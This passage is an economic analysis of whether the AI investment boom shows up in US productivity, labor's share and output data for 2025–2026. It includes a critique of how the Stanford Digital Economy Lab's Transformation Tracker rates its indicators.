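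Soto and colleagues found that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Software and computers contributed most, but imports offset much of the investment in some quarters, and the net contribution varied widely. Timing may explain part of the variation. A server that arrives in March and goes into use in May counts as an import in the first quarter and as investment in the second. The calculation leaves out inventories, where the server would be counted in the meantime.

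The categories also don't match AI investment closely. They include power facilities that serve factories as well as data centers, and they leave out networking equipment because its category includes mobile phones. One alternative is to extend the trend in computer investment from before 2023 and count everything above it as AI, but the longer the boom lasts, the harder it is to estimate what investment would have been without it. Technology companies' own capital spending is no more precise a measure. At Amazon, usually the biggest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies are also renting more of their data center space, which their capital spending leaves out.

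### Which industries are becoming more productive

If businesses are producing more because they use AI, the gains should be largest where AI can do most of the work. Soto and colleagues compared output per hour in three groups of industries:

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health |
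| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

Productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but this was also true before generative AI. Trends in the three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the note finds little sign that gains in particular tasks are adding up to gains for whole industries. It concludes that the evidence fits a "buildout phase".

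The comparison could easily miss a small effect. Surveys suggest that many firms that have adopted AI use it little, and each group mixes heavy users with light ones. A hospital that uses AI to write up patients' notes is in the same group as a steel mill that does not use it. A productivity J-curve, in which retraining and reorganization hide the gains at first, would also delay any visible effect. These limitations leave open the possibility of an effect but are not evidence for one.

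Other industry data are no clearer. According to a Targeted News Service summary of official figures, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. Wholesale trade and manufacturing are both in the medium group, and output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The best evidence that digital technology has raised productivity comes from the companies that make it. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries are about 6% of the nonfarm economy but accounted for more than 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity. They also find that making and using software accounts for about half of US labor productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017.

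The official averages for TFP growth, 0.6% a year in 2007–2019 and 1.0% in 2019–2025, give a sense of how concentrated this is, though the dates differ a little from those in the study. Software producers would account for 0.16 points of the 0.4-point increase. Since they make up 6% of the economy, their own annual TFP growth would have to rise by about 2.7 points to contribute that much. In the other 94%, an increase of less than 0.3 points would account for the rest.

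AI may well be part of this, since programmers were early users of it. But the acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, in 2017, when companies were moving their data and software to the cloud. It also resembles the boom that began in 1995 and ended in 2004, during which making and using IT accounted for half of productivity growth. If AI is now spreading more widely, TFP should also start to accelerate among software companies' customers.

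### Labor's share and capital's share

Workers received 52.7% of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, by the BLS measure. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that this share had already reached a record low of 52.9% in the first estimate for the second quarter. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of GDI in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times in December 2026. This second measure covers the whole economy, including government, and leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, while the BLS measure includes an estimate of that income. The two percentages are therefore not comparable, but both are unusually low.

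Labor's share has probably been falling faster than before. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4% while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, labor's share fell by about 0.9 points, from about 53.6% to 52.7%. Nordhaus measured a rise in capital's share of about half a point a year after 2000.

Automation is one possible cause of the fall in labor's share, but productivity, or output per hour, is growing at 2.4%, close to its long-run average. The fall therefore mostly reflects pay growing slowly relative to productivity and prices.

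Nonfinancial corporations look more like businesses that are automating. Their output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year, while labor costs per unit of output fell by 0.8% and profits per unit rose by 18.7%. But the 5.0% is hard to believe. These corporations produce about two thirds of business output, so productivity in all other businesses would have had to fall by nearly 3% for overall business productivity to grow by 2.4%. A measurement error seems more likely than such a fall at banks, partnerships and small firms.

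The AI boom could also lower labor's share before AI replaces any workers, because chip designers and cloud companies earn large profits with relatively few employees. Suppose US businesses produce $25 trillion and pay 52.7% of it to workers. If AI suppliers add $200 billion of output and pay only $30 billion of that in wages, labor's share falls to 52.4%. That 0.3-point drop, which involves no job losses or pay cuts, is a third of the estimated fall over the past year. Profits for the whole economy rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, but BEA's totals do not show how much of either increase came from AI.

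AI's own share of US output is still small. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP, up from about 0.35% in 2024. Revenue from AI services alone was about 0.5% of GDP. The increase in AI GDP was roughly a tenth of the increase in US nominal GDP, a large share for such a small sector. If AI GDP grew at the same pace in 2026, it would reach a little under 2% of GDP.

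### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker rates 12 indicators by how strongly each suggests explosive growth. These were its ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of businesses' fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth of electricity generation |
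| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labor productivity; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth of energy consumption |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. The strong third quarter would probably not change its growth ratings, because the lab uses one-year averages and business output rose by only 2.6% over the year.

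To rate an indicator, the lab first fits a straight trend to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It converts shares to a scale without upper or lower limits, so that a share cannot run past 100%. It then simulates many possible histories in which the indicator varies around its trend as much as it used to, with each deviation tending to carry over into the next period. The simulations also allow for uncertainty about the trend itself. Finally, the lab checks where the latest one-year average falls among the simulated values:

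| Position among the simulated values | Rating |
|---|---|
| At or below the 20th percentile | Contradictory evidence |
| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral |
| From the 80th percentile to just below the 95th | Mild evidence |
| At or above the 95th percentile | Strong evidence |

Six of the 12 indicators got a mild or strong rating. If nothing had changed, each would still have a 20% chance of such a rating, so two or three would get one by luck. If the indicators were also independent, the chance of six or more would be about 2%. But they are far from independent, because three of them measure the weight of computers, software or R&D in businesses' capital.

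A bigger problem is that the lab compares recent data with the old trend's 2010 value instead of extending the trend to 2026. An indicator that was already rising can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing to rise. Two made-up indicators show how much this matters. In both, "usual deviation" means the standard deviation of the one-year average, and the calculation ignores uncertainty about the trend.

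| | Capital's share | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 1997 to 2019 | Rises by 0.2 points a year | Falls from 2.8% to 1.2% |
| Trend value in 2010 | 40% | 1.85% |
| Trend extended to 2026 | 43.2% | 0.7% |
| Actual value in 2026 | 43.2% | 2.4% |
| Usual deviation | 1 point | 1.3 points |
| Rating against the 2010 value | Strong evidence | Neutral |
| Rating against the extended trend | Neutral | Mild evidence |

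The capital share in this example is exactly where its old trend would have put it, with or without AI. The lab's method would have rated it strong in about 2018. Productivity growth is now above its falling trend, but the method still rates it neutral. The method therefore favors shares that were already rising and makes a pickup in growth harder to detect after a long slowdown.

The lab chose the flat trend because it counts a continuing upward trend as evidence, and counts a previously declining indicator only if it recovers. That choice is reasonable for someone who thinks the transformation began with earlier computers and is still under way, but it is much less useful for finding out whether AI since 2022 has changed anything. According to the lab's notes, both indicators it rates as strong have continued their historical upward trends, so their ratings are weak evidence of a recent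 change. Publishing a second rating against the extended trend would help readers separate the two questions.

### What else could explain the patterns

Several of the tracker's indicators, like the growth figures, have ordinary explanations that may be at work alongside AI:

| Pattern | Possible causes other than transformative AI | What would favor AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fast GDP growth in one quarter | Spending by richer households after gains in the stock market; a recovery from weak quarters | Fast growth for two or three years |
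| Higher productivity growth since 2019 | Changes in business during and after the pandemic | A widening gap between heavy and light users of AI |
| Lower labor share | Market power; large profits at chip and cloud companies | An unusually fast fall in hours per unit of output at firms that use AI |
| More computing equipment and software in the capital stock | Higher chip prices; ordinary cloud storage | Growth in the quantity of AI computing that other industries use |
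| Higher real interest rates | Government borrowing; tighter monetary policy | Rising forecasts of long-run growth |
| More electricity generation | Hot summers; electric cars and heating | Growth concentrated around data centers, with rising output from the businesses they serve |

Part of the rise in computing equipment's share could come from higher chip prices, because the lab measures the capital stock at current cost. If a memory shortage doubles the price of a server, the servers that companies already own count for twice as much, although they can do no more work than before. Soto and colleagues describe the fast memory that AI chips need as an increasingly binding constraint.

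AI could raise interest rates even if the gains investors expect from it never come. Investors who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, which would raise rates, as would heavy borrowing by companies that build data centers.

A boom in spending or stock prices cannot explain the supply-chain measures as easily. Capital's share of each dollar spent on electronics is flat or falling slightly instead of approaching 100%, and the highest such share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century.
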